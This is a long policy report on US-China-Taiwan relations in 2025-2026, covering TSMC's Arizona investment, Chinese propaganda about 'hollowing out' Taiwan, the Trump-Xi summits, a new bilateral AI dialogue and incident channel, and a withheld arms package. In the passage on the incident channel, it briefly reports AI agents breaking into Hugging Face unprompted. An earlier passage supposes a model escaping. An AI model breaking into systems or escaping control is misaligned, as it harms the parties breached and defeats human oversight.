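The trade terms that Washington and Taipei agreed in 2026 give this argument some support. Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economics minister, told Bloomberg in October that some Taiwanese controls would "correspond to American ones" because of commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two sides reached in February. Unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not yet a crime in Taiwan, according to the Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, which carried the interview.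 Kung planned to change that by adding AI servers and the newest chips to a list of controlled goods. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* also links Taiwan's favourable treatment on chip tariffs to its "economic and national security alignment" with the United States.

The United States also depends on a Taiwanese company to carry out its controls. After new US rules took effect on 19 November 2026, TSMC moved to halt some Chinese orders for chips of the 16-nanometre generation and finer unless the customers obtained American licences. That leaves most Chinese designers with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

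Still, in late 2026 Washington did not tighten the two policies together, as it presumably would have if they were one. The Trump administration added chip restrictions in November while leaving a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan undecided. Trump had last approved arms for the island in December 2025, in a package worth $11 billion. UDN's *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定* reported in Chinese that, when asked on 4 December 2026 when he would decide on the $14 billion package, he said only that "we will make a decision".

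The record under Joe Biden fits the Chinese account better, since his administration tightened chip controls while arming Taiwan, and Jake Sullivan said openly that he wanted the largest possible lead in technology. But American arms sales to Taiwan began decades before the chip controls, and the Taiwan Relations Act would require Washington to supply defensive weapons even if China had no chip industry. Both policies concern TSMC's factories, but this connection is narrower than the one Chinese officials describe.

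### Is Washington hollowing out Taiwan?

In January 2026, the day before the US and Taiwan announced their first deal of the year, Beijing called it "an economic plunder" of the island (LexisNexis, 2026). In July, after TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, the spokeswoman Zhang Han accused the DPP of "hollowing out" the foundations of Taiwan's economy (TMTPost, *台积电将在美国亚利桑那州加码投资1000亿美元*). On 2 December, Zhu said that outside forces were draining the island's blood and that, if this continued, the transfer of high-end chip capacity would be an inevitable step towards an empty industry (state television report by Huang and Zhang, 2026, *国台办：民进党当局持续“跪美卖台”，牺牲台产业利益*).

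TSMC's plans for Phoenix have certainly grown:

| Date | Step | Announced total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces its first advanced American factory | $12 billion |
| December 2022 | The first equipment arrives, with Biden in attendance | $40 billion |
| April 2024 | TSMC adds a third factory | more than $65 billion |
| March 2025 | TSMC promises a further $100 billion | $165 billion |
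| July 2026 | TSMC promises a further $100 billion | $265 billion |
| 4 December 2026 | Trump breaks ground on the fifth phase | $265 billion |

At the December ceremony, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said he was announcing another $100 billion, and Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC later corrected them, explaining that Wei's $100 billion had already been promised in July. The White House still repeated the $365 billion figure, according to *特朗普借台积电新厂动土宣称制造业回流* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

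Most of this money will pay for buildings that do not exist yet. The plan covers ten chip factories, two plants for advanced packaging, which joins finished chips to memory, and a research centre. Only the first factory was producing chips at the end of 2026. It has made them since late 2024 using N4, a process in the 5-nanometre family. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* reports that the second factory should start production in the second half of 2027. TSMC's factories in Taiwan began mass production of the next generation, 3 nanometres, in 2022 and of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, so the Arizona factory is two generations behind them.

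An analyst quoted by Taiwan's Central News Agency, and then by Lianhe Zaobao, estimated that less than a tenth of TSMC's capacity was overseas. The estimate includes old processes as well as new ones, and factories in other countries as well as Arizona, so it probably overstates how much leading-edge production had moved to the United States. By that measure, Taiwan's chip industry had not been hollowed out as of December 2026.

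The forecast is harder to dismiss. Wei told investors in April 2025 that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond would be in Arizona once the company completed its $165 billion plan. The July 2026 promise came on top of that plan. The same analyst warned that if the overseas share of all capacity reached 30 or 40%, foreign customers would depend less on Taiwan, and the island would be easier to replace. Arbiterz's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Pact Unlocks $250 Billion Investment to Expand American Chip Manufacturing* reported that the US aims to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain, a share at the top of that range.

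Lien Hsien-ming, who heads the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, disagrees with the word "hollowing". He argues that TSMC is not removing factories from Taiwan and uses its foreign sites to meet demand that the island cannot. He may be right about the jobs, but the analyst's worry would remain, because Taiwan could make more chips every year while its share of the world's supply fell. Many Taiwanese care about that share because of the "silicon shield", the idea that other countries will protect the island as long as they need its chips.

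### What Taiwan gave and got in 2026

Washington did press Taipei. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that Trump wanted less chipmaking concentrated in Taiwan and accused it of "stealing" the American semiconductor business, a charge the Taiwanese government rejected. He could also threaten Taiwan with tariffs.

Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum on 15 January 2026 through their unofficial embassies. According to Thompson Hine (2026), an American law firm, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan's government also promised up to $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and promised favourable treatment if it taxed chips under Section 232, part of a 1962 law that lets a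 president tax imports on national security grounds.

A company building a chip factory in the United States gets a tariff-free import quota of up to 2.5 times that factory's capacity, Focus Taiwan reported from the US Commerce Department's summary. If the new plant could process 10,000 silicon wafers a month, the company could ship 25,000 wafers' worth of chips a month from Taiwan tariff-free. The multiple falls to 1.5 when the plant is finished. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that shipments above the quota would pay at most 15%, with no other duty added, and that Taiwan would get any lower rate that Washington set (UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實*).

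The formula therefore encourages companies to build in the United States without requiring them to close anything in Taiwan. A company that used its whole quota after finishing its American plant would still make 60% of the chips it supplies to the United States in Taiwan.

By 26 November, however, Washington had still not announced the chip tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Taiwan had made concessions in return for protection from a tax that did not yet exist. The bargain also cut Taiwan's general tariff, so "plunder" is too strong, but the companies did not choose freely between equal options.

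### Is the DPP giving TSMC away?

On 8 July 2026 Chen Binhua called TSMC's American investment the DPP's "token of allegiance" to Washington, as translated in Global Times' *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries*. The Chinese phrase comes from the old novel *Water Margin*, where a recruit commits a crime to prove his loyalty to a gang of outlaws. Zhang and Zhu later used a cruder slogan, "kneeling to America and selling out Taiwan". In December Zhu also said the DPP was happy for the island to serve as a "cash machine" for reviving American manufacturing.

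Taipei shares responsibility for the investment. The economics ministry has to approve the money TSMC puts into its American subsidiary, and by July it had done so six times, for a total of $44 billion. The government also supports other firms that invest in the United States. Over the summer, a state fund opened the first $800 million of financing under the January memorandum. Chiu Chen-chun, a legislator, asked on 4 December why this had gone ahead before lawmakers received the memorandum or the trade agreement. Yeh Chun-hsien, who heads the government's National Development Council, replied that the agreement would eventually go to the legislature but that work under the memorandum could start first. Premier Cho Jung-tai added that the memorandum only had to be sent to the legislature, not approved by it (UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*). Someone who distrusts the DPP could fairly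 object to that without accepting Beijing's claims about treason.

TSMC owns the factories in Arizona and its shareholders will keep any profits, so "giving away" is still the wrong description. The Taiwanese government holds only about 6% of the company. Cheng said the firms themselves were planning the $250 billion of investment. TSMC says it is expanding because American customers want more chips than it can make and want more of them made locally. It is also weighing a $22.6 billion factory in Texas and has told officials there that a property tax cut would help decide the matter. In July, Wei told investors that the Arizona spending would strengthen the American supply chain and create well-paid jobs there (ABC Color's *China acusa a Taiwán de "vender" la isla a Estados Unidos* (2026)), which was unlikely to reassure people in Taiwan.

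Taipei also limits which processes may go abroad. Taiwanese officials said in late 2025 that they would apply the N-2 rule, which requires overseas factories to use technology at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. N4 production in Arizona meets the rule while Taiwan is making 2-nanometre chips. TSMC also plans to make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona, but under the rule it would have to wait until Taiwan was two generations ahead. The rule will be harder to enforce if American customers want the newest chips made in the United States and Trump supports them.

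Trump accuses Taiwan of taking the chip industry from America, while Beijing accuses the DPP of giving it back.

### What Taiwanese readers hear

The Taiwan Affairs Office talks to Taiwanese people mostly about the economy. In the July and December briefings, its spokespeople mentioned lost industries, livelihoods and the island's long-term prospects. They did not mention the silicon shield. It would have been hard for them to do so, because the shield is supposed mainly to deter an attack by China.

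Chinese accounts also draw on worries that Taiwanese people already have. TSMC's Chinese name begins with the character for Taiwan, and critics on the island joke that it should now begin with the character for America. Global Times translates the joke as "USMC". A reporter quoted the joke at the July briefing, and Chen answered that the further the DPP went, the more those worries would come true (Dahe's *国台办回应岛内担忧台积电变“美积电”*).

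This makes the effect of the campaign difficult to measure. A poll showing that most Taiwanese people are anxious about TSMC's future would not show that Beijing had made them anxious, since Taiwanese analysts and opposition politicians give the same warning for their own reasons. A better test would be whether people blame the DPP or think closer business ties with the mainland would help, because those are the conclusions Beijing wants them to draw. When Zhu criticised Taipei in November for pressing companies to move capacity abroad, she also invited Taiwanese firms to invest in the mainland, which her office does not describe as hollowing out.

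These statements are also meant for mainland and foreign audiences. State television and the official news agencies carry them on the mainland, and Global Times translates some of them for foreigners.

### What American officials hear

Chinese leaders keep the subjects further apart when they speak to Washington. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping asked Trump to work with China against the safety risks of AI, called for both sides to address each other's economic concerns, and told him to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Global Times (2026) reports these as separate requests, none a condition for another, and does not mention TSMC. It mentions chips only when discussing the American rules issued three days earlier, which China's foreign and commerce ministries had both opposed.

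Xi seems to have mentioned those rules only indirectly, by saying that disagreements should not escalate. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thought Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to stop further export controls, which would have been a good reason not to criticize a factory he was about to celebrate. Two weeks later, on the day of the Arizona ceremony, the Chinese government warned of a technological "iron curtain", according to Expansión's *El gigante de los chips TSMC apuesta por Estados Unidos* (2026), but it was objecting to export controls.

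The same separation appeared in July 2024, when the Foreign Ministry suspended the nuclear talks and blamed arms sales to Taiwan, not chips. Chinese officials have to tell Americans what would satisfy them, and a single grievance about "containment" would give an American negotiator nothing specific to offer. The broader argument is more useful in Taiwan, where the office wants voters to blame the DPP and does not need an answer from Washington.

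### When a concession on AI touches Taiwan

Most of what American officials want to discuss with Beijing about AI safety has no obvious connection with Taiwan. If the United States explained how it tests a model before release, or warned Beijing that one had escaped, it would not be moving a chip factory or delaying a missile delivery, so Chinese officials would find it hard to present that as a retreat over the island.

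If Washington eased its chip controls to win Chinese cooperation on AI, the Taiwan Affairs Office could draw on its long-standing argument to tell Taiwanese people that Washington would trade away its support for them too. The inference would be weak, since Washington could sell more processors to China and more weapons to Taiwan in the same month. But it would look much stronger if Trump were still holding back the $14 billion arms package, and his officials would have trouble proving that the two decisions were unrelated.

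Chinese leaders agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States in September 2026, with their grievances over chip controls and US support for Taiwan both unresolved. They might have been expected to refuse if the two were truly one hostile policy, but Beijing has not let that argument limit its choices.

Taipei has less freedom because Kung is preparing to write chip export limits into Taiwanese law to match American ones. If Washington then relaxed its limits in a bargain with Beijing, Taiwan would have to either follow a deal it had not negotiated or prosecute its own companies for sales that the United States allowed.

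## The Trump–Xi summits and the new AI dialogue, 2025–2026

When Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, American and Chinese officials had held only one round of talks on AI, in Geneva the previous May, and his advisers had little interest in another. The two governments spent most of that year on tariffs and rare earths. Talks on AI resumed in 2026 as a by-product of summits that Trump and Xi Jinping held mainly to preserve a trade truce.

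### Busan and the $11 billion package

The truce dates from 30 October 2025, when the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists Chinese promises to halt the flow of fentanyl ingredients, drop export controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chip companies. Washington in turn postponed until 10 November 2026 a rule extending its trade blacklist to affiliates of Chinese firms already on it, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

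AI and Taiwan hardly figured in the meeting. In its account, Beijing listed AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with illegal immigration and telecoms fraud, and did not mention Taiwan. Trump told reporters on his flight home that Taiwan never came up. Less than four weeks later, Xi told Trump by telephone that Taiwan's return to China was an integral part of the postwar international order.

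In December Trump eased China's grievance over chip export controls but aggravated its grievance over arms sales to Taiwan. On the 8th he announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a much more powerful chip than the Biden administration had allowed. The following week his administration notified Congress of about $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, including rocket launchers and howitzers, the largest package Washington had ever announced for the island.

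Beijing announced sanctions on 20 American defence companies and ten executives on 26 December. Three days later the People's Liberation Army (PLA) began two days of exercises around Taiwan that included live fire. But unlike in August 2022, Beijing did not publish a list of cancelled talks, and it continued preparing to receive Trump in the spring. Beijing had good reason to sanction companies rather than cancel talks if it wanted the summit to go ahead. The episode provides little evidence about whether Beijing would suspend an AI dialogue, because none was under way in December 2025.

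### Beijing in May

Trump had planned to visit Beijing in early April, but the war with Iran delayed the trip until 13–15 May, according to Wikipedia's *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. He and Xi talked for more than two hours on the 14th. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it would bring "clashes and even conflicts". A Reuters report in The Citizen, *Xi tells Trump that mishandling of Taiwan could spark conflict* (2026), described the warning as stark, if not unprecedented, and noted that the American summary of the talks left out Taiwan. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes Xi's words as largely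 consistent with earlier Chinese statements.

The longer *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the White House published on 17 May also omits Taiwan. It covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, but not AI. China left AI out of its readout too, in which Xi named health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement among the fields where the two countries should cooperate more. Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention AI when he answered seven questions about the summit on 15 May, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's transcript, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

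The news that AI talks would restart came from interviews. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects the American remarks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after the first day of talks that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists. Trump said on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Beijing confirmed the talks only on 19 May, when the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a state television reporter, said that the two leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*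 (2026)).

Guo said "launch", as if there had been no Geneva talks, while the Fudan analysts wrote of resuming a mechanism that had been "effectively at a standstill". New talks may have suited Trump better than a second round of the talks begun under Biden.

Jake Sullivan thought Chinese officials suspected a trap in 2024, and Bessent gave them some reason to suspect one again. Bessent said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Beijing agreed to talk anyway. A protocol against terrorists does not require either government to limit its own laboratories or armed forces, and the Fudan analysts thought it addressed a threat that both could accept as shared.

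Bessent took charge of AI partly because David Sacks, the White House official responsible for it, had moved to an advisory role in March. Economic negotiators on both sides had also been discussing AI before the summit. Diplomats and national security officials had led the delegations in Geneva, whereas the new talks began among tariff negotiators. Beijing has mostly continued trade talks when it has suspended other talks because of Taiwan, so the link to trade may give the AI dialogue some protection. But it also means that a dispute over tariffs or chips can disrupt the dialogue more easily.

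The Fudan analysts could not determine whether the presidents had discussed chips. Trump first told reporters that export controls "didn't come up", then said they did. Reuters reported during the summit that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none by 25 May, because Beijing disliked the conditions, which included paying the US government a share of the revenue and sending the chips through the United States for testing.

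Both governments said the leaders had agreed to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", but they described its basis differently. The White House cited "fairness and reciprocity", while Wang said the bottom line was that both sides must abide by the three joint communiqués and respect each other's core interests and right to development. Beijing treats Taiwan as covered by the communiqués and core interests, and chip controls as covered by the right to development. It could therefore say later that a large arms sale to Taiwan breached the understanding under which the AI dialogue began, and Washington could answer that it had never accepted those terms.

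Wang also said his impression was that the American side "does not agree with or accept" Taiwan's moving towards independence, but he did not claim that the Americans had promised anything. DW (2026) reported that Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said his government was in close contact with Washington.

### Why a warning line, and why by September

Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, and the trade truce was due to expire in November. The summit's date depended on diplomacy, but its new subject, a channel for AI incidents, owed more to recent developments in AI.

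Shortly before the Beijing summit, Bessent described the previous month's progress in AI as "a step change in the power of one large language model". He expected another jump from Google and OpenAI. At the time, he worried that the wrong people would get hold of a model. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal or terrorist directing them. Industry leaders issued stronger warnings over the summer, and by September some were calling for a slowdown.

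Bessent's talks with Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi's visit centred on setting up an incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The leaders had agreed to the dialogue two months before the break-in, so the break-in cannot explain it. But it probably helps explain why a plan about best practices had come to include an incident channel by the autumn, though Washington also had other worries, including biological weapons.

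Trump was not pressing for any of this. On the day of the summit he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*. Xi said in public that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to participants, the Chinese side had played down runaway AI in Geneva, so the two governments had partly exchanged positions. Xi could appear as the more responsible leader while asking for limits that neither country had to define.

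### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Beijing published its account of the 24 September talks within hours, under the same title it had used in May (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026)). This time the account included a paragraph of Xi's remarks on AI. He said the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. He also said they should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", which was probably a complaint about export controls. According to the rest of the Chinese text, carried in The Tribune's *Xi Jinping urges US to oppose ‘Taiwan Independence’*, Trump agreed to maintain the dialogue and said that AI "concerns the future of humanity".

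On Taiwan, the Chinese ministry reported that Xi hoped Washington would "adhere to the correct position of opposing" the island's independence. Washington's official position is that it does not *support* independence, so "adhere" implied that Xi already had a concession he was still seeking. The Business Times described the statement as his most explicit call for Trump to change the American stance. Trump did not mention Taiwan in his formal remarks. Reports before the visit had suggested that Xi would press him to stop selling arms to the island. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Xi urges Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, cooperate on AI at summit* noted that Beijing did not disclose whether Xi had done so.

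The White House released its own fact sheet late the following night. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to the Manila Times report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two countries had set up a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology. The next exchange would take place by November. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. Trump had adopted the term earlier that month, but Chinese officials kept writing "AI" in their own texts.

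The word "next" implies at least one earlier exchange. The White House may have been counting Bessent's talks the weekend before, or the presidents' own conversation. If so, a later claim that the dialogue has met will need checking for who attended and what they discussed.

Washington and Beijing also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Beijing has usually cut military meetings first in disputes over Taiwan. If Chinese officials come to link the military channel with the AI dialogue, a US arms sale to Taiwan could lead them to close both, though the trade negotiators' role in the AI talks might keep the two separate.

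### What the incident channel is

The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and published almost nothing more about it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what kinds of notification each side would give. In 1963, by contrast, the American and Soviet governments specified the hotline's cable route, through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the equipment at each end.

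Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon set a limit on the other half of the agreement. He wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy, "but international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control". He was speaking as much to Americans who fear international regulation as to Beijing, but the remark makes it unlikely that Washington will let the dialogue produce binding rules.

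The Straits Times paraphrased Bessent as saying in his New York speech on 10 November that the two sides "had agreed to establish" the channel, so it apparently did not exist seven weeks after the summit. Bessent expected the following week's meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue.

As of early December 2026, neither government appeared to have announced that the line was working or that officials had held a first round of talks. The November deadline appeared to have been missed, unless the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counts as the exchange. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi also agreed to in May, has moved faster. It began operating in late September and held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss market access and food regulation, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board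 of Trade* (2026).

There are innocent reasons for the gap. Officials already know how to negotiate over beef, and farmers on one side and exporters on the other were waiting for results. For an AI channel, the two governments must agree on what to report and on who in each government may admit that something has gone wrong. Because of the delay, the arrangement has not yet been tested by a real incident or a real dispute over Taiwan.

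### The chip rule of 16 November

Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on advanced chips. Earlier controls mainly stopped companies from shipping processors to China, so a Chinese developer could still rent the same processors in a data centre abroad and train a model on them over the internet. The new rules restrict this remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. They took effect three days later, on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi again.

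AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the administration was closing loopholes that let Chinese companies get round its chip controls. It was also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and Beijing vowed to retaliate against such curbs. It did not postpone the summit or threaten the AI dialogue. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat now at a Beijing think tank, told Reuters that the Chinese saw "these noises as a natural part of the relationship". China's demand for the processors was also weaker than in 2022. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese companies tried to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind, according to TechRadar.

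### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump said, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

In the Chinese account, Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control. AsiaOne noted that this account left out the trade truce, rare earths, chip controls and the Nvidia scandal. On Taiwan, Global Times quoted Xi as saying that the United States should "do the right thing and avoid major disruptions", while Reuters reported that he asked Washington to "keep doing the right thing". The Reuters wording would suggest that Xi was satisfied with something Washington was already doing, most obviously its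 failure to approve more arms for Taiwan. But both outlets were translating the same Chinese statement, so the word "keep" is weak evidence. Trump's reply that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence also comes from the Chinese side.

The American account of AI at Shenzhen consists largely of television interviews. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) based its report of an agreement on what Trump told NBC the same day. The words it quotes are weaker than the headline. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and "agreed that we both have a strong interest". He added, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition". He was describing a shared opinion, with no list of guardrails and nobody assigned to write one. The Chinese statements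 about the meeting contain no equivalent of "minimum guardrails", unless "human control" counts as one. Trump also rejected strong regulation to "control and suppress" the technology that day, saying, "Frankly, I won't allow that."

Bessent's claim the next day that the leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision has the same weakness. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes that Beijing referred to human control in general but did not mention limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Officials could begin with that question if they meet.

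### The $14 billion package

Trump has not approved any new arms for Taiwan since December 2025. His administration has been holding a further $14 billion package, which he has called a negotiating chip. On 15 May, as he flew home from Beijing, he told reporters that he had heard Xi's concerns and had not decided whether to go ahead, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He had still not decided after the summits in Washington and Shenzhen, and on 4 December he again gave reporters no date.

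Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank with close ties to the administration, had urged Trump to base arms sales on Taiwan's security needs and American law, and not to use them "as bargaining leverage in any negotiation with Beijing". UDN reported that the Congressional Research Service raised the delay on 1 December in a list of questions for the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January. It suggested that lawmakers might require the executive to report to them when it holds back arms that a partner has already bought.

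Members of Congress have tried to speed up sales in other ways, but these may not help with this package. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the Taiwan PLUS Act, which would shorten Congress's review of sales to Taiwan to 15 days, as for NATO members. The 15 days would start only when the president notifies Congress, which Trump has not done for this package. The Senate Armed Services Committee has asked Congress's auditors to study how late deliveries affect American defences in the western Pacific, but an audit would not require Trump to make a decision.

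No Chinese official quoted here has said that the calm of 2026 depends on the delay, but the record since 1995 makes it likely. Beijing suspended talks over smaller sales in 2008, 2010 and 2024. The best evidence against the link is that Beijing seems to have continued its diplomacy after the $11 billion package, but in December 2025 it was still looking forward to Trump's visit. Xi has now had that visit and a state visit in return. An approval after the Miami summit would come when he had fewer meetings to protect and an AI dialogue he could suspend.

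Taiwan has not received the arms, and Xi has not had to make any specific concession in return for the delay. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, told Reuters that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Trump's officials could answer that talks lower the risk of a war in which Taiwan would need the weapons, and that Trump may still approve the package.

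### The G20 in Miami

Trump will host the G20 leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December. He told Fox News at the start of the month that Xi would come, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Trade is the most urgent business because the truce, which they extended by two months in September, expires on 10 January. Reuters expected them to extend it again in Miami.

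At the G20 in Miami, AI will probably come up only between the two presidents, because the United States has asked the group not to take up AI governance. Shen expected no great progress there. "It's going to be about stability and stability," he said, "and that's enough." Stability would not be quite enough for the AI dialogue, because the officials who are supposed to hold it still need a date, an agenda and a definition of an incident.

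## Taipei's fear of a deal made without it, 2025–2026

Xi Jinping raised Taiwan at each of his three meetings with Donald Trump in 2026, and no Taiwanese official attended any of them. Taipei had to piece together what the two men said from American briefings and from readouts that each side wrote for its own purposes. President Lai Ching-te's government maintains that Washington conceded nothing. The opposition and many analysts are less certain. The AI dialogue adds to their worries because it is one more thing that Washington wants from Beijing.

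### Precedents from 1972 and 1978

In July 1971 Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing to arrange Richard Nixon's visit, and Taipei had almost no warning before Nixon announced it. During the visit, in February 1972, Nixon privately told Premier Zhou Enlai that Taiwan was part of China and that Washington would not support any movement for its independence, which went further than the Shanghai Communiqué. The American record of that conversation stayed secret for more than two decades.

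In the early hours of 16 December 1978, the American ambassador had President Chiang Ching-kuo woken to tell him that Jimmy Carter would recognise Beijing. Carter announced it later that morning, Taipei time. Taiwanese who doubt the 2026 readouts therefore have good reason to think that a published text can omit what matters most to them, and that Taipei may learn of a decision only after it is made.

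The Six Assurances of 1982 were meant to calm such fears. At a forum in Taipei on 4 June 2026, Tang Kai-tai of the Asia-Pacific Peace Foundation recalled that American officials had dictated them to a Taiwanese vice foreign minister, Fredrick Chien, who copied them down. According to United Daily News (UDN), Tang added that Trump had the written version taken out of the State Department's safe during his first term, and so was unlikely to break the assurances on purpose. But a president can release an old document without feeling bound by it. Congress never wrote the assurances into law, but later administrations cited the assurance on consultation as a reason not to discuss arms sales with Beijing.

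### The "negotiating chip"

On 11 May 2026 Trump said he would talk to Xi about arms for Taiwan. Shan (2026), in *No surprises at Xi-Trump talks*, called this a departure from Washington's earlier refusal to consult Beijing. On the flight home from Beijing, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed the sales "in great detail". In an interview recorded before the flight and aired on 15 May, he was asked whether he would approve the $14 billion arms package. He said he was holding it "in abeyance" and that the decision "depends on China". According to Fox News' *Trump's Taiwan 'negotiating chip' remark sparks alarm*, he added, "It's a very good negotiating chip for us, frankly."

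Trump did not say what he wanted in return. Deccan Herald's *Donald Trump makes a high-risk move to win over Xi Jinping* pointed out that he had been pressing China to buy American aircraft, soybeans, beef and ethanol. Nothing in the interview tied the weapons to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China* reported that he also advised Taiwan to "cool it a little bit".

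Trump's officials tried to limit the damage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NBC that American policy on Taiwan was "unchanged" and that it would be "a terrible mistake" for China to take the island by force. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer noted that earlier presidents had also paused sales. An unnamed senior official promised Fox a decision "in a fairly short time". Trump had still not made one in early December, more than six months later.

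Taipei answered without criticising Trump. Karen Kuo, Lai's spokeswoman, called China the "sole destabilizing factor" in the region and said US arms sales reflected an American commitment under the Taiwan Relations Act. In a statement on 17 May, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Taiwan's president defends U.S. arms purchases that Trump called bargaining chip* (2026), Lai thanked Trump for past sales and called American arms "the most important deterrent" of regional conflict. He also said that Taiwan would "never be sacrificed or traded away". Three days later, in a speech marking two years in office, he said more sharply that the island's future "cannot be decided by foreign forces", a phrase that covers Washington as well as Beijing.

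On 21 May Hung Cao, the acting US Navy secretary, gave another explanation for the delay. He told senators that Washington was pausing sales to make sure it had enough munitions for the war with Iran, though he also said it had plenty. When the presidential office was asked about this, Kuo replied that Taipei had received no information about any adjustment (Blanchard and Lee, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*, 2026). In early June Trump was still "looking at" the package and said of Lai, "I'll always talk to him" (Taipei Times, *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says*, 2026). No sitting US president is known to have spoken to a Taiwanese leader since at least 1979, and such a conversation would infuriate Beijing.

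### What Taipei said around each summit

The Mainland Affairs Council (MAC), the cabinet body responsible for policy towards China, said there had been "no surprises" on the first day of the Beijing summit. Liang Wen-chieh, one of its deputy heads, did not find Xi's warning of conflict especially severe, since senior Chinese officials had said similar things before. A cabinet spokeswoman, Michelle Lee, said Taipei welcomed any action that helped regional stability and managed the risks of "authoritarian expansion". On 16 May Shen Yu-chung, another deputy head of the MAC, said Trump had made no commitment to Beijing on Taiwan or arms sales, which he called a very important signal. According to Liberty Times, he also told reporters that people were reading too much into the supposed threat to the Six Assurances.

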